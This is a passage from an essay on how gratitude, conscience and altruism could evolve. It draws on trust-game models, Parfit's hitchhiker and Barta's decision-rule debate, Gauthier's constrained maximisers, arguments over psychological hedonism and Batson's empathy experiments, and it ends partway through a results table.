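Gratitude continues to spread only if the grateful, who earn 2, do better than the ungrateful, who earn 3 − 2p. This happens when trusters recognise more than half of their partners (p > 1/2). If they recognise 80 per cent, for example, the ungrateful earn only 1.4 and gratitude takes over. If they recognise 20 per cent, the ungrateful earn 2.6 and become more common.

When p is between 0 and 1/2, gratitude therefore spreads when it is rare and declines when it is common, so the population settles at about half grateful. When exactly half are grateful, trusters do equally well whether they help an unrecognised partner or hold back. The two types earn the same if trusters help unrecognised partners a fraction p/(1 − p) of the time. If p is 0.2, trusters would help one unrecognised partner in four, and both types would earn 1.4 as partners. Both would do better in a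 wholly grateful population, where partners earn 2, but ungrateful individuals would earn even more there, so they would spread until the mixture returned.

### Conscience as a commitment

An ungrateful person cannot get the same advantage by promising to repay, because they would earn 3 by breaking the promise and 2 by keeping it, and a truster who knows their type can predict that they will break it. The economist Robert Frank made a similar argument in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), where he asked whether a self-interested person would be better off with a conscience. A conscience makes cheating unpleasant, so it can commit a person to honesty even when cheating would be profitable. If other people can detect the conscience, that person gets opportunities that a purely selfish person would miss.

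Frank suggested that emotions have outward signs, such as blushing, that people cannot fully control. In his model, these signs make honest people look more trustworthy on average, but some dishonest people look just as trustworthy, and both types can survive.

In his book *Passions within Reason* (1988), Frank added that looking for such signs takes effort. The same trust game shows why this matters. Suppose that trusters can learn a partner's type for certain, but only by paying 0.25. Checking a partner earns an average of

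2x + 1(1 − x) − 0.25 = 0.75 + x

which is more than the 2x from helping blindly only if x is below 0.75. If 90 per cent of people are grateful, nobody checks, and the ungrateful earn 3 against the grateful people's 2. The grateful share therefore falls until checking becomes worthwhile again, at 75 per cent. Checking also has to beat holding back, which it does only if x is above 0.25. If gratitude is rarer than that, trusters neither check nor help, both types earn 1, and a few grateful newcomers have no advantage. Costly vigilance can thus protect gratitude once it is fairly common but cannot explain how it first became so.

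Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed a general method for such problems in 1992. Preferences determine how people play a game, their play determines their material payoffs, and the payoffs determine which preferences become more common. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach, because selection acts on preferences through the behaviour they lead to. Güth and Yaari used it to show that a preference for reciprocating another player's conduct can spread when players know one another's preferences, even though acting on it lowers a player's material payoff at the time. The derivation above follows the same steps.

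In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya examined how much depends on that knowledge. They let matched players observe each other's preferences always, never or with some probability in between. When players always observe them, any outcome stable under selection must be efficient, meaning it gives the highest fitness available to the players as a group. When players never observe them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game, in which neither player could gain fitness by changing only their own behaviour.

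In the trust game, mutual trust is efficient because it gives the pair a total of 4, while the other outcomes give 3 or 2. But it is not a Nash equilibrium, because the partner could gain by not repaying. If p is zero, nobody helps a partner in a mostly ungrateful population, and both types earn 1. In a mostly grateful population, trusters help everyone, and the ungrateful do better. The grateful therefore attract no more trust than the ungrateful, and cooperation collapses.

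Dekel and his co-authors also found that some inefficient outcomes are stable when preferences are invisible but become unstable with even a tiny chance of observation. Similarly, in the trust game, a rare grateful person earns 1 + p, so gratitude begins to spread at any p above zero. However, a slight chance of recognition is not enough for gratitude to take over.

### Mimicry

People who never repay favours can benefit from looking grateful. Trivers recognised that once emotions such as gratitude regulate the exchange of favours, selection will favour people who fake them. This objection is more serious than the observation that people sometimes misjudge one another, because it means that p is not fixed. Each improvement in mimicry lowers p, and perfect mimicry reduces it to zero.

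Even a costly sign of gratitude does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose that trusters help everyone who displays the sign and nobody else. The display raises a grateful person's earnings from 1 to 2, so it is worthwhile for them only if it costs less than 1. It raises the earnings of a mimic, who intends to betray the truster, from 1 to 3, so it deters mimics only if it costs them more than 2. A display that costs everyone the same cannot meet both conditions, because mimics gain more from being trusted.

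Frank's argument therefore requires signs that are much easier for sincere people to produce than for insincere people. Involuntary expressions could qualify, if a grateful person produces them without effort while an ungrateful person has to act convincingly for a long time. A record of past behaviour is harder to fake than an expression, but a selfish person can build a good one by repaying favours while others are watching, then cheat when the stakes are high.

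Some evidence suggests that people can read intentions to a limited extent. In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported that students who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance whether their partners would cooperate in a one-off game. This gives some support to the claim that p is above zero. It does not show that p is above 1/2, and practised liars have little reason to try to deceive anyone in a laboratory conversation.

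A simulation also illustrates how much depends on recognition. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), Wang, Hughes and colleagues trained 50 artificial agents to play games in groups of five. In one game, the agents earned rewards by collecting apples, but apples stopped growing unless some agents left the field to clean up waste, which earned them nothing. In another, apples grew back only if the agents left enough unpicked. Each agent learned within its lifetime from its own apples plus an internal reward that could depend on how well the others were doing. This internal reward evolved across the population, and each agent's fitness was its own score (apples minus penalties).

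When the program matched agents at random, evolving these rewards did not help with the cleaning game and helped only moderately with the other. When it grouped cooperative agents together, the total harvest was high in both games. Grouping achieved nothing without the evolved rewards, so the agents needed both a social motive and cooperative partners.

The program measured each agent's cooperativeness from its behaviour, such as the amount of cleaning it had done in the previous round. No agent could look cooperative by any other means, which removed most of the problem of mimicry. Wang and colleagues also found a solution that worked with random matching. All five players shared one internal reward, and selection favoured rewards that led to a larger total for the group. In the cleaning game, the evolved reward was close to a simple pleasure in other agents' success. But an ungrateful player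 could not enter a group without adopting the group's reward, so the threat that makes the trust game difficult did not arise.

A motive to make sacrifices for others may be able to evolve even if nobody can see it. Andrew Delton and colleagues argued in 2011 that our ancestors could rarely be sure whether they would meet someone again. Suppose repaying a favour means giving up 1 unit of benefit, and failing to repay someone who does come back means losing future help worth 10 units. Repaying is then worthwhile on average whenever the chance of another meeting is above 10 per cent, so even a person who is 85 per cent sure of never seeing a benefactor again should repay. In Delton and colleagues' simulations, selection produced agents that cooperated even when the evidence suggested they would meet a partner only once.

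Mimics pose less of a threat here, because the advantage comes from keeping a relationship going rather than from appearing to be a certain kind of person. But returning a favour is advantageous only while the two people might meet again. To explain why someone would return a favour when they are certain that nothing will come of it, Delton and colleagues must also assume that such certainty was too rare among our ancestors for selection to have made gratitude depend on it.

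## Repaying with nothing to gain as a value or as a decision rule

Delton and colleagues' simulations can explain why people repay favours when another meeting is unlikely. Repaying a favour when one knows that nothing will come of it is harder to explain. Derek Parfit described such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and he offers the only other driver a reward for taking him home. He can pay only once he is there, and he cannot lie convincingly. If he always does what is best for himself, he knows he will not pay. He therefore cannot sincerely promise to, and the driver leaves him behind.

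In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, Silas Barta (2010) changed the story so that the man and his rescuer never speak. A being called Omega, which perfectly predicts what people will do, finds the man near death. It will rescue him only if it predicts that he will give it one cent from his bank account after he recovers. Barta made the price absurdly low so that readers would feel inclined to pay. Everyone who survives this encounter pays, although by then they have already been rescued and paying can only cost them.

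Barta calls a situation that lets only such people through a "Parfitian filter". He adds that the predictor need not be perfect. Suppose it is right 60 per cent of the time, so it rescues 60 per cent of payers and 40 per cent of non-payers. If a man's life is worth V cents to him, a payer can expect 0.6(V − 1) cents and a non-payer 0.4V cents. The payer does better if his life is worth more than three cents to him.

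### Two explanations of one payment

Barta gives two explanations of why a survivor pays. On the value explanation, the survivor's utility function gives weight to Omega's gain as well as his own, and he would rather Omega had the cent. On the decision-rule explanation, he values only benefits to himself, but he has a kind of decision rule that survives the filter.

Suppose that being alive is worth 1,000,000 cents to a hitchhiker. Three possible hitchhikers would work out their choices as follows:

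| Hitchhiker | Worth of paying | Worth of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, counts only what his act will cause | 999,999 | 1,000,000 | Refuses |
| Also values each cent Omega receives at 2 | 1,000,001 | 1,000,000 | Pays |
| Selfish, counts how he would have fared as someone who makes this choice | 999,999 | 0 | Pays |

Omega would have left the man in the top row to die. The man in the bottom row has the same utility function but uses different probabilities. When he considers refusing to repay, he gives his survival a probability of 0, because Omega never rescues people who would refuse. Barta compares this with timeless decision theory, a proposal by Yudkowsky that also keeps an agent's values the same but changes the probabilities it attaches to its choices.

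The calculation may seem to let a choice made today change a past rescue, and a commenter on the post, writing as Perplexed, objected that information appeared to be running backwards in time. Barta answered that the prediction and the payment both result from how the man's mind worked when Omega examined it. Similarly, a programmer can read a program's code, predict that it will print "pay", and decide on that basis whether to rescue it, without anything travelling into the past.

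Barta applies the same two explanations to parents. They may value their children's welfare as well as their own, or they may value only their own welfare but be limited to decision rules that survived natural selection. Selection takes the place of Omega, and the mind passed down the generations that of the hitchhiker.

He also applies it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two accomplices can each shorten their own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Yudkowsky had argued that the textbook payoffs misdescribe most people, who care about a friend and do not want to betray one. Barta suggests that the payoffs could be accurate, and that the prisoners may care only about their own time in jail but stay silent because of a decision rule that earlier filters favoured. He claims that caring leads to the same acts as self-interest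 combined with a good decision rule, not that people don't care about their friends or children.

### Links that are not causes

Barta took the idea behind this decision rule from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. People usually choose an act because it will cause the end they want, such as lighting a fire to cook rice. Drescher argues that an act can also be a means to an end it does not cause, if the end would not have happened had the person been disposed to act differently. He calls this kind of connection acausal, and the cent is connected to the rescue in this way.

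Barta illustrates the difference with ice cream. Someone choosing between flavours normally needs to consider only what the choice will cause. But suppose eating their favourite flavour would shorten a stranger's life. If they eat it anyway, they should expect that others in the same position have done the same, and will do so, for the same reason. Some of those choices may have harmed them. On Drescher's view, people tend to call an act ethical when the person acting considers acausal links, and selfish when that person considers only causal ones.

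Few people reason like this before returning a favour. Drescher suggests that they feel the means-end link without recognising it. He compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a large sum in a sealed box only if it expected the player to leave a smaller, visible sum on the table. Many players feel drawn to leave the visible money, even if they end up taking both. Drescher suspects that natural selection favoured minds that respond to means-end links whether or not they are causal. When people don't recognise a moral intuition as a response to such a link, they instead perceive an "otherwise-ungrounded inherent deservedness" in others.

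Barta concludes that gratitude and love are how acting on an acausal link feels from the inside. A survivor feels that Omega deserves the cent, and a parent feels love for the child. Barta compares this with eating sugar, which we experience as sweetness rather than as a rapid intake of energy.

However, the comparison creates a problem for his explanation. The saccharin experiments suggest that rats want sweetness itself, whatever made selection favour the taste. If love is related to acausal links as sweetness is to energy, the natural conclusion is that parents act out of love and value what love makes them value. Barta accepts that the feeling psychologically produces the decision. His account of parents may then be compatible with the value explanation, since his would be an ultimate explanation of why love exists and the other a proximate explanation of how it works.

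Barta also uses acausal links to defend people who cannot justify their moral judgements. Joshua Greene's dissertation reviews experiments in which researchers described an act and removed every bad consequence people might mention. Many participants still condemned the act, and some said they just knew it was wrong. Greene took this as a sign that people rely too much on poor intuitions. Barta replies that if the best choice sometimes brings no future benefit, people who choose well will sometimes be unable to name one. He grants that not everyone who falls back on principle is choosing well. But someone acting on a terminal value would also have no further end to name, so the participants' failure to give a reason does not help decide whether they had such a value or were following a decision rule.

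### A dislike of breaking promises

Perplexed thought that human morality needed no new decision theory. In this view, natural selection gave people an ordinary or nearly ordinary tendency to maximise utility and fine-tuned the utility function. It also gave them body language that makes lying difficult, the ability to read it in others, and an aversion to breaking promises.

With these abilities, two ordinary people can solve Parfit's original problem. The hitchhiker promises to pay. The driver, who is not omniscient, looks at him and judges that he is probably sincere, so it makes sense to take him home. Once there, the hitchhiker pays because he would dislike breaking his promise more than he dislikes losing the money. Perplexed expected every step to be rational by the standards of an economics textbook. The account works only if the driver can recognise trustworthy people often enough,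 the same condition as in the trust game.

The account does not work for Omega, because Omega and the hitchhiker never speak, so there is no promise to keep. Barta argued that Perplexed would have to say that the survivor had a terminal value of keeping a promise nobody had received. Perplexed refused to consider the case, arguing that selection could only have shaped people for common situations, which involved human drivers and spoken promises. This is a reasonable answer to the question of how human motives evolved, but a weaker answer to the question of what kind of agent would do well in every situation, which was part of what interested Barta.

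Another commenter suggested that a person who pays is accepting a limit on what they may do rather than pursuing a goal. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits side constraints. Perplexed disliked adding constraints to a theory that already had utilities, and knew of no way to infer constraints from behaviour. Perplexed had rarely met anyone who would keep a promise when the stakes were high enough, which suggests that people assign a large but finite disutility to breaking one.

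The commenter pjeby went further and denied that people maximise anything. On this view, people mostly act to keep feelings and perceptions within tolerable limits, so a survivor might pay because he could not bear the guilt of refusing. Another commenter replied that one could still describe this as maximising utility by subtracting a point for every degree of excess guilt. But that description would fit almost any behaviour, and it would no longer support Perplexed's specific claim that selection had worked on a dislike of breaking promises.

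### What choices can measure

Perplexed thought the value explanation had a practical advantage, because an experimenter could measure parents' concern for their children by offering the parents trade-offs. Suppose a parent gives up a meal worth 4 units to them so that their child can eat, but will not give up one worth 6. The parent seems to value the child's meal at about 5. This method could not measure a selfish utility function hidden behind a self-sacrificing decision rule.

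Barta answered that the parent's choices fit more than one utility function. A parent who valued only their own meals could make the same sacrifices with the right decision rule. The experimenter who arrives at 5 has assumed that the parent uses the ordinary rule.

Perplexed proposed separating one motive from another by comparing what hitchhikers give drivers they have made a promise to with what they give drivers they have promised nothing. The difference would show how much the promise matters, which would distinguish honour from liking for the driver. But it would not show whether the promise matters because the hitchhiker dislikes breaking it or because he follows a rule of keeping promises. Perplexed eventually dropped the argument and suspected that both of them had misunderstood what economists mean by revealed preference.

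### Whether the decision rule is simpler

Both explanations predict the same payment, but Barta prefers the decision rule because it assumes less. The value explanation makes the questionable assumption that the survivor cares about Omega for its own sake. The decision-rule explanation requires that the survivor's rule can pass the filter, but Barta does not count this as an extra assumption because it follows from the filter, which both explanations already include.

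Perplexed first objected that acausal links were themselves unnecessary entities, then accepted that Occam's razor, the preference for explanations with fewer assumptions, was neutral between the two explanations. Barta maintained that the razor was neutral only about the limit on decision rules, and that assuming an additional value still counted against Perplexed.

Barta treats decision rules and values inconsistently. The filter implies that survivors pay, but not how their minds produce the payment. If it follows from the filter, without further assumptions, that a survivor's decision rule makes him pay, then it follows equally that his values make him pay. Honour, gratitude, fear of hellfire, or enjoyment of giving money to beings like Omega would each get him out of the desert, and Barta himself says it makes no difference which of them makes him pay.

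A better argument for the decision rule is that it might replace several values at once. Perplexed needs honour to explain the hitchhiker, loyalty to explain the prisoners and love to explain the parents. Barta regards each added value as more ad hoc than the last, while a single rule that counts acausal links could cover all of them. This simpler explanation would be a real advantage if the rule made correct predictions.

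Barta's rule does not specify how much weight to give acausal links, so it cannot explain why parents do more for a daughter than for a niece, or why a prisoner might protect a friend but not a stranger. When a commenter complained that he had never said which decision theory he meant, Barta answered that he meant those that give weight to such links. The commenter called this almost a tautology, because a Parfitian filter by definition tends to remove rules that give them no weight. Perplexed asked how much weight they should get, and whether calculating it would require knowing evolutionary history, but Barta considered this beyond the scope of his post. A utility function with a separate weight for each person is longer, but it can at least describe these differences in treatment. William Hamilton's theory of kin selection, which Perplexed recommended to Barta, also gives a reason to expect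 some of them.

People can also easily invent a filter to suit a conclusion. Barta had previously used the hitchhiker to defend intellectual property. In his version, authors play Omega and create works only for a public that will pay. A commenter reversed the argument by giving that role to authors who release their work freely on condition that others do the same. Barta replied that this version lacked essential features of the original, since an author's wish to profit does not undermine his ability to produce work. Even if he is right about that case, explaining moral feelings by past filters requires independent evidence of which filters people's ancestors faced.

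### How far parents resemble hitchhikers

One commenter doubted that parents face anything like the hitchhiker's problem. Omega examines the hitchhiker, rescues him and then receives his payment. Nobody examines a parent, and a parent's care goes to a child, not to the people who raised the parent. Barta answered that the parallel requires only a process that does what Omega would do, not one individual who does all of it.

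A more serious difference is who loses by refusing. A hitchhiker who would refuse dies in the desert. But a woman might be raised well by devoted parents and, because of a mutation, have no concern for children. She has already had the benefit of her parents' care. If she eats the food that other mothers would give their children, she may live more comfortably than those mothers do. Her line may die out, but on the decision-rule explanation she values only herself, so she loses nothing she values. Selection can remove her genes from the population even though selfishness was never a bad policy for her.

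Barta could reply that she should reason from her own choice to her parents' choices, because she resembles them, and that she would not exist if people like her did not feed their children. But the mutation breaks that resemblance, so the argument from self-interest works better for a lineage than for an individual. A commenter on the post offered the alternative, describing morals as the part of people's utility function that benefits their genes more than it benefits them.

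Perplexed told a parable that fits selection more closely. A bee lands on a red flower and delivers pollen before it finds out whether the flower contains nectar. The flower already has what it needs, so providing nectar only uses up its resources. But the other red flowers in the field are its siblings and carry the same genes. If one is empty, they all are, and after a few disappointments the bees move to the white flowers in the next field. The following year there are no more red flowers. Barta saw this as an example of his own point. The parable shows how a disposition to repay past benefits can spread without a predictor. It cannot show whether that disposition belongs to a mind's values or to the way it makes decisions, because a flower has no values and makes no decisions.

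### Adults who do not want children

Some adults do not want children but care for them devotedly if they have them. A commenter who had been sceptical of Barta came to think that this favoured the decision rule, reasoning that if concern for children were a terminal value, adults of childbearing age would want to have them. Barta had initially not seen how this pattern helped his theory, and asked how it involved acausal links any more than wanting children did.

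Perplexed had already defended the value explanation by arguing that the birth of a child changes the state of the world without changing the parent's utility function. For example, someone's utility might be their own comfort plus half the welfare of each child they have, with no separate term for the number of children. If a child with a good life has a welfare of zero and a neglected one has a welfare of −20, a childless person has no reason to want a child, but a parent has a strong reason not to neglect one. Perplexed added that people can discover what they value, and that some parents report a dramatic change of outlook after their baby's first smile.

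Wanting to have children and valuing their welfare are different desires, and adults who have only the second are not evidence against terminal values.

### Fooling the predictor

Another objection was mimicry, which also limited the spread of gratitude in the trust game. An organism that fooled Omega would be rescued and keep the cent, so it would do better than one that paid. Barta rules this out by stipulating that Omega cannot be wrong, but real drivers can be fooled.

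Barta sees the difficulty of lying as another example of a filter, since a better liar might never have won anyone's trust. This resembles Frank's argument about conscience and has the same problem, which is that some people are honest only until the stakes are high.

The objection affects parents differently because, as a commenter pointed out, they have nobody to fool, even hypothetically. A parent who only appears to feed a child will usually lose the child. Cuckoos avoid this by laying their eggs in other birds' nests, but they succeed because the other birds raise the chicks, not because they imitate devotion themselves.

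### Cases in which the explanations part

Barta calls his two explanations observationally equivalent. Both fit the payment to Omega, because he designed them to, but their predictions can differ in other cases. A commenter proposed a test with a predictor called Nomega, which was not in the desert and has never given the hitchhiker a ride.

Suppose that Nomega needs a cent and has never rescued or made a prediction about anyone. A survivor who values the gains of such beings should give it the cent. A selfish survivor who counts acausal links should keep the cent, since nothing he has or hopes for depended on whether he would give it. Other cases separate these two from Perplexed's hitchhiker, who is selfish apart from his dislike of breaking promises:

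| Situation | Values the other party's gain | Dislikes breaking promises | Selfish but counts acausal links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega rescues only future payers and never speaks to them | Pays | Would refuse, so Omega leaves him | Pays |
| Nomega needs a cent | Pays | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| A driver rescues everyone and asks for no promise | Pays | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| A driver rescues people whose promises are sincere | Pays | Pays | Pays |
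| A driver hears a promise, then tosses a coin to decide | Pays | Pays | Keeps it |

An observer could tell the three apart by seeing all five situations, but not from the sincere promise alone. The price each would pay also helps to distinguish them. The selfish survivor should pay anything up to the value of his life if Omega is always right, but no more than a third of that if it is right 60 per cent of the time. There is no obvious reason for a dislike of breaking promises to depend on the driver's accuracy.

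Both explanations can be revised, though. Someone who defends the value explanation can say that the survivor values repaying those who rescued him, not Omega's gain in general, and so he too would give Nomega nothing. The important test is then the driver who rescues everyone. A survivor who values repayment should still pay this driver, while a selfish one has no acausal reason to, because the driver would have rescued him anyway. In Bartlett and DeSteno's experiments, participants did more for someone who had helped them, although the help had not depended on any prediction of what they would do. This fits valuing repayment better than it fits carefully calculating acausal links.

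A cruder decision rule, such as always repaying a benefactor, remains possible. It could have evolved because help usually did depend on a reputation for repaying, and it would misfire when help was unconditional. Barta argued similarly about the first parent in a species to care for its young. He agreed that no acausal link could explain that parent's behaviour, since its own parents had not cared for it, but argued that its descendants would act as though they recognised one. If the rule does not have to follow acausal links exactly, behaviour alone gives little reason to call it a rule rather than a value.

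### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier defended an earlier version of the decision-rule view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which contrasts two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act with the highest expected utility, given what others are doing. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who share its disposition, even when it could gain more by exploiting them, provided that cooperation is likely to leave it better off than if nobody cooperated. Both maximisers want the same things, and neither needs to care about the other player.

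Suppose that they play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if neither does, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Half the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. With probability q, a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a fellow cooperator and gets exploited. On average, constrained maximisers earn

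1/3 + (p − q)/6

and straightforward maximisers earn

1/3 + q/3

Constraint is therefore the better disposition if p is more than three times q. Gauthier assumed that people were translucent, meaning that others could judge their disposition better than by guessing but not with certainty. He did not need them to be transparent, as Parfit's hitchhiker is.

Gauthier argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit disagreed. He imagined a man who, while a robber is threatening his family, takes a drug that makes him irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. Likewise, it may be in the hitchhiker's interest to be someone who will pay, and still be against his interest to pay once he is home.

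Perplexed drew a similar distinction by replacing the hitchhiker with a robot whose battery is running out. A passing motorist looks up the model, learns that it does not return favours, and drives on. The obvious lesson is that the designer should build the next model differently. The designer could make the robot value repayment, or leave its values alone and give it a rule like Gauthier's, and the motorist would stop in either case.

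### Principles as values or as strategies

Richard Ngo, who writes on artificial intelligence and ethics, has given general arguments both for counting moral principles among a person's values and for treating them as decision rules. In favour of counting them as values, he observes that people tend to care about principles such as honesty for their own sake, perhaps because this was the most reliable way for evolution to make them cooperate. Moral intuitions are also only proxies for strategies that worked for human ancestors, so in new conditions the intuition and the best strategy will sometimes conflict. Even if love began as a strategy for building strong relationships, most people would still want love to exist in the world after it had stopped being useful.

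Against this, Ngo argues that valuing cooperation for its own sake while also pursuing it for its benefits seems like double-counting. Suppose someone would lose 7 units of fitness by telling the truth and gain 5 through a better reputation. They should lie if fitness is the standard. But if they foresee the gain and also have an inborn liking for honesty that stands in for the same 5 units, they will count the gain twice, as 10 units, and tell the truth at a net loss of 2. Selection could avoid this by weakening the liking in creatures that understand reputation well, much as the bonus in Samuelson and Swinkels's model corrects only for what an agent misjudges.

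Ngo also finds some principles difficult to express as a utility function over outcomes. An honest person does not usually want to maximise honesty in the universe, and would not tell a lie to prevent two lies by strangers. A rule about one's own conduct captures this more easily. One could write a utility function that penalises only one's own lies, but it would rank acts as well as their results.

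His own compromise is to value the welfare of others, and their ability to pursue their goals, for their own sake, and to treat principles such as honesty as strategies. He bases these strategies partly on the fact that people meet repeatedly and partly on decision theories that, like Barta's, consider logical connections between different people's choices.

Such theories leave open how far back an agent should go when it asks which policy would have been best. The selfish hitchhiker who pays Omega follows the policy he would have wanted before the rescue. He could go back further, to before he knew whether he would be the one with a cent to spare or the one who needed it. At that point, even a selfish person might prefer a policy of giving whenever the other party would gain more than the giver lost. He would then give Nomega its cent, just as he would if he valued its welfare. Ngo is tempted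 by the idea of deriving concern for others in this way, but finds it very unclear how far back an agent is justified in going.

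## Whether a motive shaped by selection can be a terminal value

Barta and Perplexed disagreed about which motives are terminal values, but both assumed that people have some. Others doubt this. They suspect that love, honour and the taste for sugar are all means to something else, such as fitness or pleasure, or that a person made of genes, reward circuits and reflective thought has no single set of ends.

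### Whether people really want fitness

Parents evolved to love their children because that love raised fitness. This can seem to imply that a loving parent is really after fitness. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues nearly draw this inference in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), a paper on why people help those they are close to. They take Hamilton's theory of kin selection to mean that individuals try to secure the survival of their genes more than their own welfare. On this view, giving food to a close relative can be selfish, because the relative carries some of the giver's genes.

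Hamilton's theory explains which dispositions spread. It does not imply that anyone is trying to spread genes, because the cause of a desire can differ from its object. A woman may have taken up the cello because her school had a spare one, but she does not play to keep spare instruments in use. Similarly, a parent may love a child because loving parents left more descendants, yet want only for the child to thrive.

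If people wanted fitness, learning what affects it should change their other desires. But people who use contraception still want sex, and adoptive parents love children they know are unrelated to them. The claim that the wish for fitness is unconscious, and unaffected by conscious knowledge, would need separate evidence. The fact that love evolved is not evidence for it, because selection could have produced love with or without such a wish.

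The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry on terminal values describes friendship, curiosity and similar values as having been instrumental to fitness before they became terminal. It calls this an example of "subgoal stomp", in which a means displaces the end it served, as when a student starts working for good grades to get a job and ends up caring more about the grades. The term does not fit evolution, because no ancestor had fitness as a goal that could be displaced. Friendship was a means to fitness only in the sense that it led to more descendants.

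Learning the history of a motive can still correct people's beliefs about why they have it. A father may think he loves his daughter for her unusual charm, when he would have loved any child he had raised from birth. He is wrong about the source of his love, but he can still want her welfare for its own sake.

### Whether people want only pleasure

In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson quotes La Rochefoucauld's remark that the most disinterested love is "but a kind of bargain", and calls this the orthodox view in Western thought. Its most resilient version is psychological hedonism, which holds that people's only terminal values are getting pleasure and avoiding pain.

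Joseph Butler objected in the eighteenth century that people could not enjoy getting things unless they already wanted them. A meal pleases a hungry man because he wants food. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, in their book *Unto Others* (1998), found this inconclusive. Even if the man must want food to enjoy it, he may want it only because he expects to enjoy it.

Sober and Wilson tried to settle the matter by asking which of three kinds of parent natural selection would favour. An altruistic parent wants the child's welfare as an end. A hedonistic parent wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, but feels good when the child does well and bad when it does not. A pluralistic parent has both kinds of motive. Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that altruism was less likely than hedonism to arise by mutation, or that it used more energy. But they thought it would produce parental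 care more reliably, and selection would favour this because a parent who fails to provide care may have no grandchildren.

Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, sets out the steps that would lead an altruistic parent and a hedonistic parent to help their child. Both notice that the child needs help and work out what would help most. The altruist wants to do whatever would help the child most, and so does it. The hedonist wants to avoid pain and needs a further belief to form a wish to help. One version of the hedonist believes "if I don't help, I will feel bad". Another already feels bad about the child and believes that helping will stop the feeling.

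Two of Sober and Wilson's arguments concern the link between a hedonist's beliefs and feelings. The link may occasionally fail, so that a parent who knows the child is ill feels nothing. It must also produce feelings of the right strength, because the pleasure of a healthy child has to outweigh the pleasure of chocolate ice cream. Stich answers that selection solved the same problems for fear. A person who sees a tiger must fear it much more than stubbing a toe while running away. Selection could have given people a terminal desire to avoid danger, without any feeling in between, but it gave them fear. Stich also credits Edouard Machery with pointing out that an altruist's desires need tuning too, since the desire for the child's welfare has to outweigh the parent's other terminal desires.

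Sober and Wilson's third argument favours the pluralistic parent, who has two motives for helping. If each motive worked 90 per cent of the time and they failed independently, the parent would help 99 per cent of the time. Stich grants that backup systems improve reliability, but points out that they also have drawbacks and that people have only one heart and one liver. Sober and Wilson did not show that the benefits of a second motive would outweigh its drawbacks.

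Stich takes their remaining argument more seriously. A hedonist's care depends on the belief that helping will make her feel better, and experience or argument can overturn that belief. Suppose a mother stays up for weeks with a sick baby and feels no better for it. If she helps only for relief, she may conclude that helping does not bring it, and she would then stop caring for the baby altogether. An altruist's care does not depend on that belief.

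Stich answers that the link between helping and relief need not be an ordinary belief. Minds also contain information that reasoning cannot easily revise, which he calls *sub-doxastic states*. On Noam Chomsky's account, people speak by grammatical rules they cannot state, and their mistaken theories about grammar do not affect those rules. Young children's expectations about physical objects may likewise persist in adults who have learned physics that contradicts them. If the link between helping and relief is similarly fixed, the hedonistic mother will keep caring for her baby whatever she experiences. Selection would then not favour the altruist for being more reliable.

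Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson have not ruled out that parents are hedonists. His reply creates a problem for hedonism, though. A mother with a fixed link between helping and relief would go on helping after years of evidence that it brought her no relief, and it is then not obvious that she helps *because she expects* relief. Stich counts her desire as instrumental because it comes from a wish to avoid pain and a representation of how to do so. Someone who thinks an instrumental desire requires an expectation that responds to evidence could call the same desire terminal. A fixed representation would also rescue the claim that people unconsciously pursue fitness, since they might have a fixed, false representation that every child they raise carries their genes. Being able to survive any evidence in this way gives us little reason to accept a hypothesis.

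Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson's case against Stich in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011). In *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither* (2016), he based the argument on mental effort instead of reliability. An egoist has to work out what would help and then what helping would do for the egoist. A creature that simply wants to help can skip the second calculation, and so act faster and with less attention. Schulz thought that selection for saving effort does not always lead to altruism, and that it could also produce creatures that want to reciprocate, or that want to perform certain helpful acts without caring about anyone's welfare.

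His argument is hard to weigh without knowing how much time and effort the second calculation takes. If a feeling of distress supplies the answer automatically, an egoist may decide as quickly as an altruist. Piccinini and Schulz, in *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism*, add that it matters whether each generation has to learn to help. They argue that a terminal desire to help others is adaptive where helping was reliably useful from one generation to the next, which is truer of caring for infants than of doing favours for acquaintances.

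### Helping when it is easy to leave

Selection might have produced either kind of parent, so deciding between them requires evidence about motives. Nobody has a drug that removes only a parent's distress, but people can often end their distress at another's suffering by walking away. Batson used this fact to test his *empathy-altruism hypothesis*. The hypothesis, as Batson and Shaw (1991) state it in *Evidence for Altruism*, is that empathic emotion produces motivation whose ultimate goal is to benefit the person for whom one feels it. Empathic emotion here means sympathy or compassion, not distress at an unpleasant sight.

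Batson and colleagues published the best-known experiments in 1981. Students watched what they believed was live video of a woman, Elaine, receiving electric shocks in a study. She reacted badly and explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her sensitive to shocks. The experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students knew that if they refused, they would have to watch the remaining trials. Others had already watched all they had agreed to watch and could leave.

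In the first experiment, Batson and colleagues varied empathy by telling each of 44 students that Elaine's values and interests were either like or unlike her own. In the second, they gave 48 students a placebo. Some students heard that it would cause a feeling of warmth, so they put their warmth down to the pill and took their response to Elaine to be mostly distress. Others heard that it would cause uneasiness, and took their response to be mostly empathy. These are the numbers who offered to take the shocks:

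| Students | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike them (less empathy) | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
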